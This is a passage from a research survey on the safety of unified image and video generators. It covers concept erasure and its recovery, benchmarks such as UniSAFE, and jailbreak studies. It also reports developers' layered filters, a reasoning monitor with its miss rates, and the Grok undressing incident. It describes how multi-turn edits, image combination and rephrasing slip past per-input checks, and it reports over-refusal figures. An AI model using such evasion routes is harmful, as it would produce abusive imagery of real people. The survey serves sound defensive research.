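*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves Infinity's weights unchanged and guides its scores away from an unsafe concept and towards a safe one. It skips the two coarsest grids, where a single token can represent both a naked body and the beach behind it, and the finest grids, which only add detail. The method makes generation about 9% slower. *SACE* (2026) cautions that such methods leave the concept in the weights, where a sophisticated attack might still reach it.

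#### Self-improving codebooks

The codebook method described earlier, in which a model judges its own pictures, removes harmful directions from the vectors that stand for image tokens. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* also tests how much the repeated rounds contribute. Each round added 100 pairs of harmful and harmless pictures. The share of sexual pictures fell from 12.8% to 6.6%, then 4.6%, then 4.1% over three rounds. A single round with all 300 pairs lowered it to 4.7%. The share of violent pictures fell from 39.8% to 20.5% after three rounds and to 23.5% after a single round. Repetition helped a little, but most of the gain came from having more pairs.

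| Method | Model | What it changes | Nudity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | Janus-Pro 7B | first five layers | 57.7% → 24.8% | 25.4 → 50.4 |
| S-VARE | Infinity 2B | cross-attention and feed-forward layers | 75.9% → 7.4% | 31.1 → 32.8 |
| Codebook editing | Janus-Pro 7B | codebook vectors | 9% → 5% | 67.9 → 68.3 |
| Obliviate | Janus-Pro | LoRA weights across the backbone | 55.8% → 1.1% | 12.4 → 12.3 |

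*Results that each method's own developers report. The prompts and the pictures used to calculate FID differ, so only changes within a row are meaningful.*

On the sexual prompts from I2P, Obliviate lowered Janus-Pro's rate from 14.4% to 5.2%, about the same final rate as with codebook editing. The results are only roughly comparable because the two groups didn't test the model in exactly the same way, so the starting rates differ.

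### Knowledge that may survive erasure

After erasing the five kinds of object from Janus-Pro, Shakibania and colleagues ran POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present in a picture. The score hardly changed, from 87.8 to 87.5, so general vision survived changes to layers that understanding and generation share. But POPE doesn't test the erased objects, so a model that no longer draws a tench may still be able to recognise one in a photograph or describe one in words.

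A model trained to stop drawing a concept could plausibly still describe it. Obliviate's loss covers only image tokens, and its training on Janus-Pro left the text output layer and the encoder for user-supplied pictures unchanged. The earlier experiments on modal aphasia also showed that a model can draw something it can't describe, so the reverse seems possible too.

*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) offers indirect support. It reports that when unified models were trained on a series of understanding tasks, generation was more fragile than understanding. Forgetting on the understanding tasks ranged from 4.7 percentage points in Bagel to 10.4 in Chameleon, while the models could lose most of their ability to draw recently learned subjects. Their general drawing ability barely changed, however. Models learn about nudity and common objects in pretraining, so the results for recently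 learned subjects are an imperfect guide to how fragile those concepts are.

Codebook editing did little damage to Janus's scores on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. This is unsurprising because Janus processes user-supplied pictures with a separate encoder that doesn't use the codebook. Emu3 uses the same image tokens to process and generate pictures, so editing its codebook could also affect what it recognises.

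Researchers could ask a model to draw, describe and identify each erased subject before and after training. This would show whether a model that can no longer draw a subject can still describe or identify it. The answer matters most for harms such as help with building a weapon, where erasing the diagram does little good if the model can still write out the steps.

### Recovering erased concepts

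Erasure may also leave a model able to draw the concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish avoidance, where a model steers away from a concept it could still draw, from removal, where it becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any circumstances. They found that erased concepts often resurfaced in diffusion models under closer testing. Some methods that resisted one kind of test failed another, and the more resistant methods tended to do more damage to the model's ability to draw unrelated concepts.

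ESD behaved more like avoidance in these tests. Obliviate's target has the same form, so Obliviate may have the same weakness, although training on whole pictures could make a difference. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested ESD and another method on diffusion models and found that a little further training could bring erased concepts back.

No comparable tests appear to exist for erasure in token-by-token models. Shakibania and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try adaptive attacks, which search for weaknesses in a particular edited model. Researchers wrote the difficult prompts in Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion with diffusion models in mind. Zhong and colleagues used the same prompt sets on Infinity because no attack benchmark existed for next-scale models.

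Prompts from diffusion research can also make a token-based model look safer than it is. Fan and colleagues noticed that Janus-Pro produced nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, for many unusual prompts, both before and after erasure. The model probably couldn't interpret these prompts. The Ring-A-Bell results are still informative, because the unedited Janus-Pro produced nudity for more than half of the prompts, but stronger tests would need prompts adapted to each model. They should also check whether an edited model completes a harmful picture that another model has begun. Obliviate includes training against this, while S-VARE does not.

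### Erasure in video generators

Published erasure methods for video mostly apply to diffusion and flow models. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *CleanVideo* that, unlike in a still image, a concept in video can emerge gradually and look different from frame to frame, so a fixed intervention may miss it or cause blurring and jitter. Their method intervenes only when a gate detects the concept, and they tested it on three video diffusion models. It withstood attempts to recover the concept when the protected system was left intact, but someone with access to the weights could alter that system.

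Other methods differ in what they reuse from image erasure. *FADE* (2026) trains a video model on the same reversed-guidance target as ESD, so it doesn't need videos without the concept. *EraseAnything++* (2026) covers image and video flow models and moves their predictions for an unwanted concept towards those for an empty prompt. *VideoEraser* (2025), which presents a method that needs no training, reports that existing erasure methods don't adapt easily to video. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) learns which layer to change and how. The method removed sensitive content and particular people's identities from Wan2.2-5B and CogVideoX-2B.

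Concept erasure seems to be untested in models that generate video token by token. Emu3's developers designed it for video as well as text and images, but Shakibania and colleagues tested erasure only on its image version. Obliviate trains on the whole sequence, so it would cover every frame of a video, which might suit concepts that emerge gradually. It would also take a lot of computation, because Emu3 uses 4,096 tokens for a single image.

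## Benchmarks and adversarial tests across text, image and editing tasks

Most safety benchmarks for multimodal models test either written answers or pictures. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests both, with 6,802 cases covering seven combinations of input and output.

Four of the seven tasks require the model to produce an image. It generates one from a written prompt, edits a supplied image, combines two supplied images, or generates an image and then edits it over three further turns. The other three require a text answer to a request given as plain text, as text inside an image, or split between an image and a written message.

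### One harmful aim in several forms

Lee and colleagues started from "unsafe triggers", the smallest elements that make a request harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed each trigger in an ordinary setting to produce a description of the harmful output, called a target, and then wrote one test case per task for that target. If the target is a family photograph in which someone holds a weapon, one case is a request for the whole scene, another is a harmless family photograph with a request to add the weapon, and a third includes separate pictures of the family and the weapon. Two experts reviewed every set of cases, and a third settled disagreements.

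The benchmark has 781 image targets, each in four forms, and 1,226 text targets, each in three. The harmful aim is the same whether a model is asked to edit an image or generate one from scratch, so if it produces more harmful images by editing, the difference must come from the form of the request or from how well the model performs each task.

Comparisons between text and pictures are less exact because the two groups of tasks share no targets. Only the text targets cover cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm, and only the picture targets cover copyright and the use of people's likenesses. But the same procedure produced all the cases, and the same judges rated all the answers on the same scale. With two separate benchmarks, a gap between text and pictures might only mean that one benchmark had blunter requests or a stricter judge.

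The same model can get very different safety results on different benchmarks. On Uni-SafeBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct was rated both-safe on 98.7% of malicious text requests, but UniSAFE's judges rated 48.7% of its answers to written requests harmful. Rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be combined into one comparison.

### Ratings and judges

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B act as judges. A refusal scores 0, a harmless output 1, a moderately harmful one 2 and a highly harmful one 3. Lee and colleagues report the mean score, called the average risk rating, alongside the attack success rate.

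The average rating can change while the attack success rate stays the same. Four responses rated 0, 0, 2 and 3 have an average of 1.25 and an attack success rate of 50%. If the model had given harmless answers instead of refusing, the ratings would be 1, 1, 2 and 3, raising the average to 1.75 but leaving the attack success rate at 50%.

| Model | Draw | Edit | Combine | Four turns | Written request | Request in image | Split request |
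|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% | 6.2% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 26.5% | 36.0% |
| Bagel | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% | 54.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | – | – | – | 50.3% | 22.6% | 36.3% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | – | – | – | 54.1% | 13.2% | 39.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% | 44.3% | 32.8% | 34.6% |
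| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 49.8% | 47.2% | 43.3% |
| BLIP3-o | 61.6% | – | – | – | 47.7% | 47.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | – | – | – | – | 48.7% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

*Attack success rates for nine of the 15 models, from Lee and colleagues. A dash marks a task that they did not test on that model.*

Of the twelve systems tested on both the drawing task and the written-request task, all except Nexus-GEN, an open model, produced harmful output more often when drawing. Show-o, the predecessor of Show-o2, had the largest gap (60.6% when drawing against 15.5% on written requests), followed by GPT-5.

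Some rows compare one model's text with another model's pictures. Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. They also paired Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen-Image, a separate image generator whose attack success rate on drawing requests was 73.1%.

BLIP3-o combines a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with a diffusion generator trained on top of it. Its rates on the three text tasks are within about one percentage point of Qwen2.5-VL's, as expected, since the language model is unchanged. But 61.6% of its images were harmful, so preserving the backbone's text behaviour did not make the attached image generator safe.

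#### Stricter human ratings for text

Lee and colleagues also had three people rate a sample of outputs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen pair. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the judges' average ratings had a correlation of 0.962 with the human ones. The judges therefore ranked the combinations much as people did, but the correlation could be this high even if the judges were consistently stricter or more lenient.

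| System | Judges, picture / text tasks | People, picture / text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.03 / 0.48 | 1.10 / 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.58 / 1.27 | 1.65 / 1.56 |
| Qwen pair | 1.97 / 1.67 | 1.98 / 1.98 |

*Average risk ratings, calculated from the task-level ratings that Lee and colleagues report.*

People and judges nearly agreed on pictures, but people rated the written answers as more harmful than the judges did. In the human ratings, the gap between pictures and text disappears for the Qwen pair, almost disappears for Gemini, and shrinks but remains for GPT-5. UniSAFE is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 is safer in text than in pictures, but weaker evidence for the general bias against image safety that Lee and colleagues report.

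### Editing, combining and multi-turn requests

UniSAFE's strongest comparisons are among its four image tasks, because these share the same targets. GPT-5 was least safe when combining two images, with an attack success rate of 34.8%, compared with 26.4% when it generated the same targets from a text prompt. With 781 targets, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A safety check applied to each input separately could miss such cases, because each picture and the instruction are meant to seem harmless alone. Multi-turn requests raise a similar problem because each edit may look minor, so a check has to cover the whole conversation or the finished picture.

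Gemini's attack success rate was highest for multi-turn requests (53.9%) and edits (51.6%). Lee and colleagues describe the commercial systems as markedly riskier when combining pictures or editing over multiple turns than when handling ordinary requests. But Gemini's attack success rate was no higher for combining pictures (43.5%) than for drawing (44.0%). Only its average risk rating rose, from 1.32 for drawing to 1.62 for combining pictures. The higher rating could mean that Gemini refused fewer requests, that its harmful pictures were more severe, or both.

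Open models mostly showed the opposite pattern. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% for drawing to 26.1% for combining pictures and 17.4% over four turns. Nexus-GEN's fell from 42.6% to 28.2% and 19.4%. These drops probably reflect failures at the harder tasks rather than greater caution. A multi-turn case produces the harmful picture only if the model carries out a chain of edits correctly, and a failed edit can leave a harmless picture. Bagel, a stronger editor, reached 60.2% over four turns.

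If that explanation is right, open models could become less safe on these tasks as their editing improves, unless developers also train them to recognise harm that builds up across pictures and turns. Peng and colleagues found a similar relationship between following prompts and drawing harmful pictures.

UniSAFE supports this relationship less strongly than Lee and colleagues suggest. They report a correlation of 0.53 between a standard drawing score and harmful pictures, but it is based on four models and appears to use only the drawing task. The correlation is about −0.28 when calculated with each model's average over all its picture tasks, which the same comparison lists.

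### Unified models and diffusion models

A model that understands requests better could also be more likely to fulfil harmful ones. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, tested this by comparing two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with Bagel, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They gave each model 1,184 unsafe prompts and generated ten pictures per prompt, with all external filters switched off. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled the pictures, and it agreed with people on 89.2% of a sample of 400.

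The unified models generally produced more unsafe pictures than the Stable Diffusion models. On long, descriptive prompts, the average share of unsafe pictures was 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% for Turbo. Among the unified models, it ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus-Pro.

#### Damaged pictures

Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often produced garbled pictures or fragments of the prompt's text when given complicated prompts, and that the classifier usually labeled these outputs safe. To measure the effect, they chose 50 complex prompts from 4chan posts and wrote a harmless version of each.

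| Model | Damaged, harmless prompts | Damaged, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0% | 0% |
| VILA-U | 0% | 0% |
| TokenFlow | 4.5% | 0% |
| Bagel | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Janus | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 75.5% | 80.0% |

*Share of damaged pictures, from Leng and colleagues.*

The diffusion models failed about as often on the harmless prompts, so a reaction to unsafe words can't be the main cause. A test with prompts translated into Chinese supports this conclusion. The two diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures because they couldn't interpret the prompts, while an average of 18.3% of Janus's pictures and 24.3% of VILA-U's were unsafe.

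Damaged pictures could account for much of the gap on 4chan prompts. A second, less accurate classifier flagged 1.2% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as unsafe on these prompts, compared with 7.6% from Turbo and 10.6% from Bagel. If the damage rates above held for all 500 prompts, the unsafe shares among undamaged pictures would be roughly 6%, 22% and 11%. Large would still look safer than Bagel, but Turbo would look less safe. This calculation probably overcorrects, since the 50 prompts were chosen for their complexity.

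#### Filters and training data

Leng and colleagues turned external filters off, so differences in filtering can't explain the main comparison. Filtering can explain the very low rates for DALL·E 2, which the researchers tested separately through OpenAI's filtered service.

Training data is harder to rule out. A model that has seen little nudity or gore may draw them badly even if it understands the request. Leng and colleagues acknowledge "dataset disparities" between the models but do not control for them.

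Leng and colleagues' own results suggest that training data matters. VILA-U and TokenFlow produced no damaged pictures on the 50 unsafe prompts, so both seem able to interpret such requests. Yet on the full set of 4chan prompts, the second classifier flagged 38.7% of VILA-U's pictures and only 8.0% of TokenFlow's. Leng and colleagues also left TokenFlow out of a test on sexual prompts because it can't produce explicit pictures. Missing training data would explain that inability better than poor understanding would.

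Models that only generate images can also have high rates. On short prompts that state the unsafe content outright, the second classifier flagged 49.0% of the pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, which has no text output. The rates were lower for Janus (39.0%) and TokenFlow (39.7%), but higher for Bagel, VILA-U and Janus-Pro. A model's training data and its ability to follow a prompt seem to matter more than whether it is unified.

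Leng and colleagues also tested whether unified models make prompts more toxic when they rewrite them. Rewriting instead lowered average toxicity from 0.368 to 0.247 with Bagel, 0.210 with Janus and 0.117 with Janus-Pro. This agrees with the earlier finding that written plans tend to describe a scene in more neutral terms.

#### Fake images

The second half of the study tested whether four detectors could tell that pictures made from 2,000 harmless captions were artificial. The detectors generally did worse on pictures from unified models. On one set of captions, a public detector recognised 47.8% of Janus's pictures and 60.0% of VILA-U's, but more than 81% of those from each diffusion model.

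Here the detectors' training data explains most of the gap. When Leng and colleagues trained a detector from scratch on pictures from all seven models, it recognised more than 90% of each model's pictures. More detailed prompts still made unified models' pictures harder to detect, with the retrained detector's accuracy falling from 93.4% to 79.9% on TokenFlow but staying near 99.7% on Turbo. A detector trained only on Janus pictures worked almost perfectly on Janus but poorly on the other models, so platforms that rely on such detectors would need to retrain them as new generators appear.

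### Frontier models side by side

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) gives results for five models that answer in text and two that generate images, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5.

| Model | Text benchmarks | Text attacks | Picture-and-text benchmarks | Picture-and-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
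| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 68.0% | 68.3% |

*Share of safe responses, from Ma and colleagues. All the responses are text.*

On ordinary benchmark prompts, both image generators scored below every language model in the table. The detailed results for 315 toxic prompts give a safe rate of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5, counting refusals as safe. The report's summary gives 60.00% and 47.94%, which are also below every language model's score.

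That doesn't establish how much safety is lost between text and pictures, because the image generators are different models from the five language models and were tested with different prompts and judges. Comparisons across the table's columns can also mislead. GPT-5.2 appears far safer under attack when a picture is involved, but the text attacks included methods that adapt to the model's replies, whereas the picture-and-text attacks came from fixed datasets.

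The text average also includes a multiple-choice test of social bias, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 99% and Qwen3-VL 45%. Without that test, Qwen3-VL would average 89.0% and overtake Gemini 3 Pro, at 85.3%.

In tests of attacks on image generators, Ma and colleagues report safe rates of 54.00% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67% for Seedream 4.5. They don't count refusals as safe, so a low safe rate can reflect refusals as well as harmful pictures. In one attack on nudity, Seedream refused 58% of the prompts and produced harmful pictures for 12%, leaving a safe rate of 30%. The worst-case rates of harmful pictures, averaged over nudity, violence and hate, were much closer, at 27.67% for Nano Banana Pro and 38.33% for Seedream. Most of that gap came from hateful content, where one attack on Seedream succeeded 84% of the time.

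Nano Banana Pro and Seedream also seem to avoid harm in different ways. Nano Banana Pro often drew a milder version of what was requested. In a test based on Chinese regulations, it refused 6.9% of requests for violent or sexual content, while Seedream refused 26.3%.

Several of the models tested, including Seedream 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current. *GenOlympiad* (2026), an October test of drawing ability, covers Seedream 5.0 Pro and uses GPT-5.6 to rewrite prompts. Nano Banana Pro still had the highest overall score on that test among closed image generators, ahead of the newer Nano Banana 2. Safety tests are also expanding to cover more than overtly harmful imagery, as *FVH-Bench* (2026) does. No newer study appears to repeat UniSAFE's shared-target comparison on current models.

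### Jailbreak studies

Attacks designed for multimodal models expose weaknesses that ordinary benchmark requests can miss. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* shows through experiments on Bagel and Janus-Pro that a model's understanding and generation abilities can weaken each other's safeguards. *UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 495 requests in seven categories to study cases where text and a picture are more harmful together than either is alone. Xu and colleagues found, in tests that included gpt-image-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, that rephrasing a message without changing its meaning can change whether an image generator refuses.

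### Causes of failures and sources of refusals

Different causes can lead to the same benchmark score. When the harmful request appeared inside an image, Show-o had an attack success rate of 0.0% and an average risk rating of exactly 1.00. Since a refusal scores 0, the judges evidently rated every answer as harmless output and none as a refusal. Show-o scored only 0.274 on MMMU's questions about images, so it may have been unable to read or carry out the requests.

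Show-o2 answered 54.1% of written requests harmfully, compared with 15.5% for its predecessor, Show-o. Lee and colleagues suggest that the change of backbone from Phi-1.5 to Qwen2.5 is partly responsible. Greater ability, different training data or a loss of refusal behavior could each produce the same increase, and the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish safety from inability by asking models to judge their own outputs. Their self-awareness score is the share of outputs on which the model and the external judge agree about whether the output is harmful. Many models scored around 60%. But a model that called everything unsafe would agree with the external judge on about two thirds of Bagel's drawings, so a score of 60% is little evidence that a model recognises harm.

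Refusals are just as hard to trace. Lee and colleagues separate system-level refusals, where the service returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the reply begins with a phrase such as "I cannot". On text requests, GPT-5's refusals were mostly model-level, while Gemini's were mostly system-level. On image tasks, both gave only system-level refusals, which Lee and colleagues think may come from additional filters.

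This distinction describes what the user receives, not which component made the decision. A filter can return a polite written refusal, and a service can turn a model's own decision not to draw into an error message. A milder picture could come from the image model's training or from software that rewrote the prompt first. Xu and colleagues used an open language model for their analysis of causes because outsiders can't inspect the safeguards in deployed systems.

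GPT-5's results therefore have at least three possible explanations. Refusal training may not have carried over to images, a separate image generator may never have had such training, or the image filters may be more permissive than the text safeguards. Testing the image model with its filters off, as Leng and colleagues did with open models, would help distinguish between these explanations, but only OpenAI can run that test on GPT-5.

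## Developers' safety documents and incidents in released systems

Developers know which of their safeguards refused a request, and they publish some of this information in system cards and model cards, which describe a model's testing and safeguards at release.

### GPT-4o's three layers

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described GPT-4o as an autoregressive model in which one network handles all inputs and outputs, including images. OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasted the generator with DALL·E, a diffusion model, and called it "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". This description doesn't specify what kind of image tokens the generator uses or whether another network produces the final image.

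The image generator is native to GPT-4o, but the chat model calls it as a tool, and safeguards act at three points. The chat model can refuse to call the generator. If it makes the call, text and image classifiers can block the request. After the image is generated, more classifiers and a "reasoning monitor", a multimodal model trained on OpenAI's content policies, can block the image before the user sees it.

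The chat model's refusals use ordinary refusal training, applied to image requests. The model declines in text instead of starting an image. Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to make the same decision. OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals.

| Test prompts | Filters only | Filters and chat-model refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by human testers | 95.5% / 94.1% | 97.1% / 85.6% |
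| Automated attacks | 96.9% / 89.9% | 97.5% / 83.0% |
| Realistic requests | 92.9% / 99.6% | 93.2% / 99.3% |

*Safety score / share of acceptable requests that the system did not refuse, from OpenAI's addendum. Higher is better for both.*

Chat-model refusals cut unsafe results on the human testers' prompts from 4.5% to 2.9%, but over-refusal rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. They made almost no difference on realistic requests.

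These figures understate the effect of refusal training on its own. OpenAI added the refusals to filters that were already running, so the measured gain excludes every harmful request that both would have stopped. The addendum has no results for refusals alone or for a system with no safeguards.

"Unsafe" here also means contrary to OpenAI's policy, which changed between DALL·E and GPT-4o. OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E from drawing any public figure. It allowed GPT-4o to draw adult public figures who had not opted out, but still tried to block some pictures of them, including erotic and hateful ones. A harmless picture of a politician would therefore have counted as a failure for DALL·E but not for GPT-4o.

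OpenAI was stricter about children and at launch barred edits to photorealistic pictures of them. It enforced this with a classifier that recognised 97% of the 1,113 such pictures in a test set. About one in five of the pictures the classifier labelled as children showed something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5

By April 2026, OpenAI had changed the first layer of its safeguards. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that screen each request before it reaches the image model, and it no longer lists refusals by the chat model. The reasoning monitor then checks the input text and images and the finished image. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's architecture, so the description of GPT-4o as autoregressive may not apply to it.

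The card gives the rate of violating pictures before any filtering. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce violating pictures, had a grader judge each picture ten times, and checked which violating ones each layer would have caught. It tested an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can use tools before drawing.

| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
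| Violating before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |

*Results on adversarial prompts, from OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0.*

OpenAI attributes the lower rate in thinking mode to "safe completions", training that teaches a model to turn a harmful request into a safe one. This is unusually direct evidence that safety training can change what a released system draws. But the two modes also differ in reasoning and tool use, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the training changed the network that draws or only the instructions it receives. If only the instructions changed, the protection came from the text, as seems to have happened when Bagel and similar models wrote a plan first.

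Thinking mode produced about 70% fewer violating pictures per attempt than instant mode, but violating pictures that got past the filters made up almost the same share of all pictures in both modes (0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in instant mode). Thinking mode's violating pictures were harder to catch. The filters would therefore probably have stopped most of the violating pictures that thinking mode avoided.

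The two filter layers complement each other better. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 20 of the 685 violating pictures in instant mode and 56 of the 464 in thinking mode. The actual numbers, 27 and 58, are only slightly higher, so when one layer misses a picture, the other still has a good chance of catching it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. Language models now check requests at the first layer, and a further check analyzes the input picture and prompt together to detect malicious edits, which addresses requests whose parts look harmless alone. On adversarial prompts, the system showed users an unsafe picture 1.09% of the time with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. Neither improvement was statistically significant. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for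 a successor, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

*Results for Sunburst in five of the nine categories and overall, from OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5.*

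The card combines all blocks in one column, so the results for sexual prompts don't establish that the model readily draws sexual content and depends on filters to hide it. The first layer may have stopped most of these prompts before the model drew anything, in which case the figures are little evidence of what it would have drawn. The April card avoided this problem because the pictures were graded before the filters were applied.

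Neither 2026 card includes an over-refusal rate, although OpenAI published one for GPT-4o, so a low rate of unsafe pictures could partly reflect filters that also block many harmless requests. The rates also depend on OpenAI's choice of prompts and definition of harm. Lee and colleagues used their own prompts and judges and found a far higher rate of harmful pictures in GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI system.

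#### Text safeguards adapted to pictures

OpenAI also wrote an image version of its biological-risk policy for text. It did so after a bioweapons expert reviewed pictures for Images 2.0, such as infographics about making dangerous substances, and found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. The reasoning monitor applies the image policy to everything that goes into and comes out of the generator. OpenAI reports that the monitor performs about as well as its counterpart for text. The method was reused from text, but it monitors the generator from outside and does not change the generator itself.

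For Images 2.5, OpenAI converted its language-model tests of biological and cyber capability into drawing tasks. Each model had to produce a picture containing its written reasoning and a final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the threshold for high capability. OpenAI was measuring capability, but researchers could use the same format to test whether a model draws an answer that it would refuse to write.

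### Video generators

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes similar filters for a model that generates video with sound. Classifiers check the prompt, then scan frames of the finished video, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's architecture in the card.

OpenAI tested the filters on videos from a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, a term developers generally use for a model that tries to fulfil every request. The results therefore measure the filters and not any refusal training. Across six categories, safety scores ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The self-harm filter also blocked 5.4% of acceptable videos, the highest rate of the six.

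At launch, OpenAI said Sora 2 would not generate public figures from text prompts. Yet according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), OpenAI acted against videos of people such as Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. The original block may have failed, or OpenAI may have chosen not to apply it to people who had died. The filter scores don't show which explanation is right, because a video the policy allows doesn't count as a failure.

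OpenAI has since withdrawn the product. TechInformed reported closing dates of 26 April 2026 for the app and website and 24 September for developers' access. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) linked the decision to a shortage of computing power, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the safeguards failed.

Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) covers a model that creates and edits video through conversation. Google DeepMind calls the model "transformer-based" but doesn't disclose how it generates frames. The term applies to both token-by-token models and many diffusion models. The safeguards include filtering the training videos, filters in production, and SynthID, an invisible watermark that helps people identify a video as artificial but doesn't prevent harmful content.

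Google DeepMind also restricted the ability to change what people say in an existing video while it studied how to offer this safely. The restriction protects people even if the model would fail to detect a malicious request, but it also rules out legitimate uses, such as correcting a misspoken word. The card has no rates for unsafe videos or over-refusal.

### Google's image models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a "natively multimodal" model that can return both text and images, so the model could decline a drawing request in words. For the architecture, the model card refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the model on which Google built this one. The output limit is given in tokens, but that doesn't establish that the model predicts image tokens one at a time.

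Google DeepMind lists more kinds of safety training than OpenAI does in its image cards. It describes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning from human and "critic" feedback, and it also lists filtering of the training data and the finished product. It doesn't report how much any of these measures reduces harmful pictures. It also doesn't say whether the training examples included requests for pictures, so readers can't tell whether Google reused refusal training for images or expected text training to carry over.

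The card compares the model with up to five others on nine measures of drawing and editing, with margins of error, but gives no rate for harmful pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), from June, lists the same safeguards and also gives no rates.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the base model met the company's child-safety requirements for launch, and that most failures in automated safety tests were false alarms or not serious. These results may be reassuring about the base model, but they don't measure the later model's images. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page shows how quickly these products change, listing an October card for Nano Banana 2.1, an image model, and a November card for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

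### Models with public weights

Most of these layers are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. OpenAI and Google run their filters on their own servers, where users can't remove them. But someone who runs Janus-Pro on their own computer can leave out any filter around it, and DeepSeek's sample code already skips the point where the model could refuse in words.

A developer of an open model therefore has to put the protection in the weights or hold back part of the model. Meta held back Chameleon's image generation by releasing versions that produce only text. A developer could instead erase concepts from the weights before release, although a user with the weights might be able to train them back in. Safety results for a closed product with its filters running are a poor guide to how an open model of the same design would behave.

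### The Grok image edits

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a picture and a few words to do this, and that some of the edits showed children in sexualised positions or being physically harmed.

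Estimates of the scale measure different things. A study by the research group AI Forensics, reported by Computer Weekly and based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of cases, and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. Vergnolle cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Neither figure is an attack success rate, because neither includes the requests that Grok refused.

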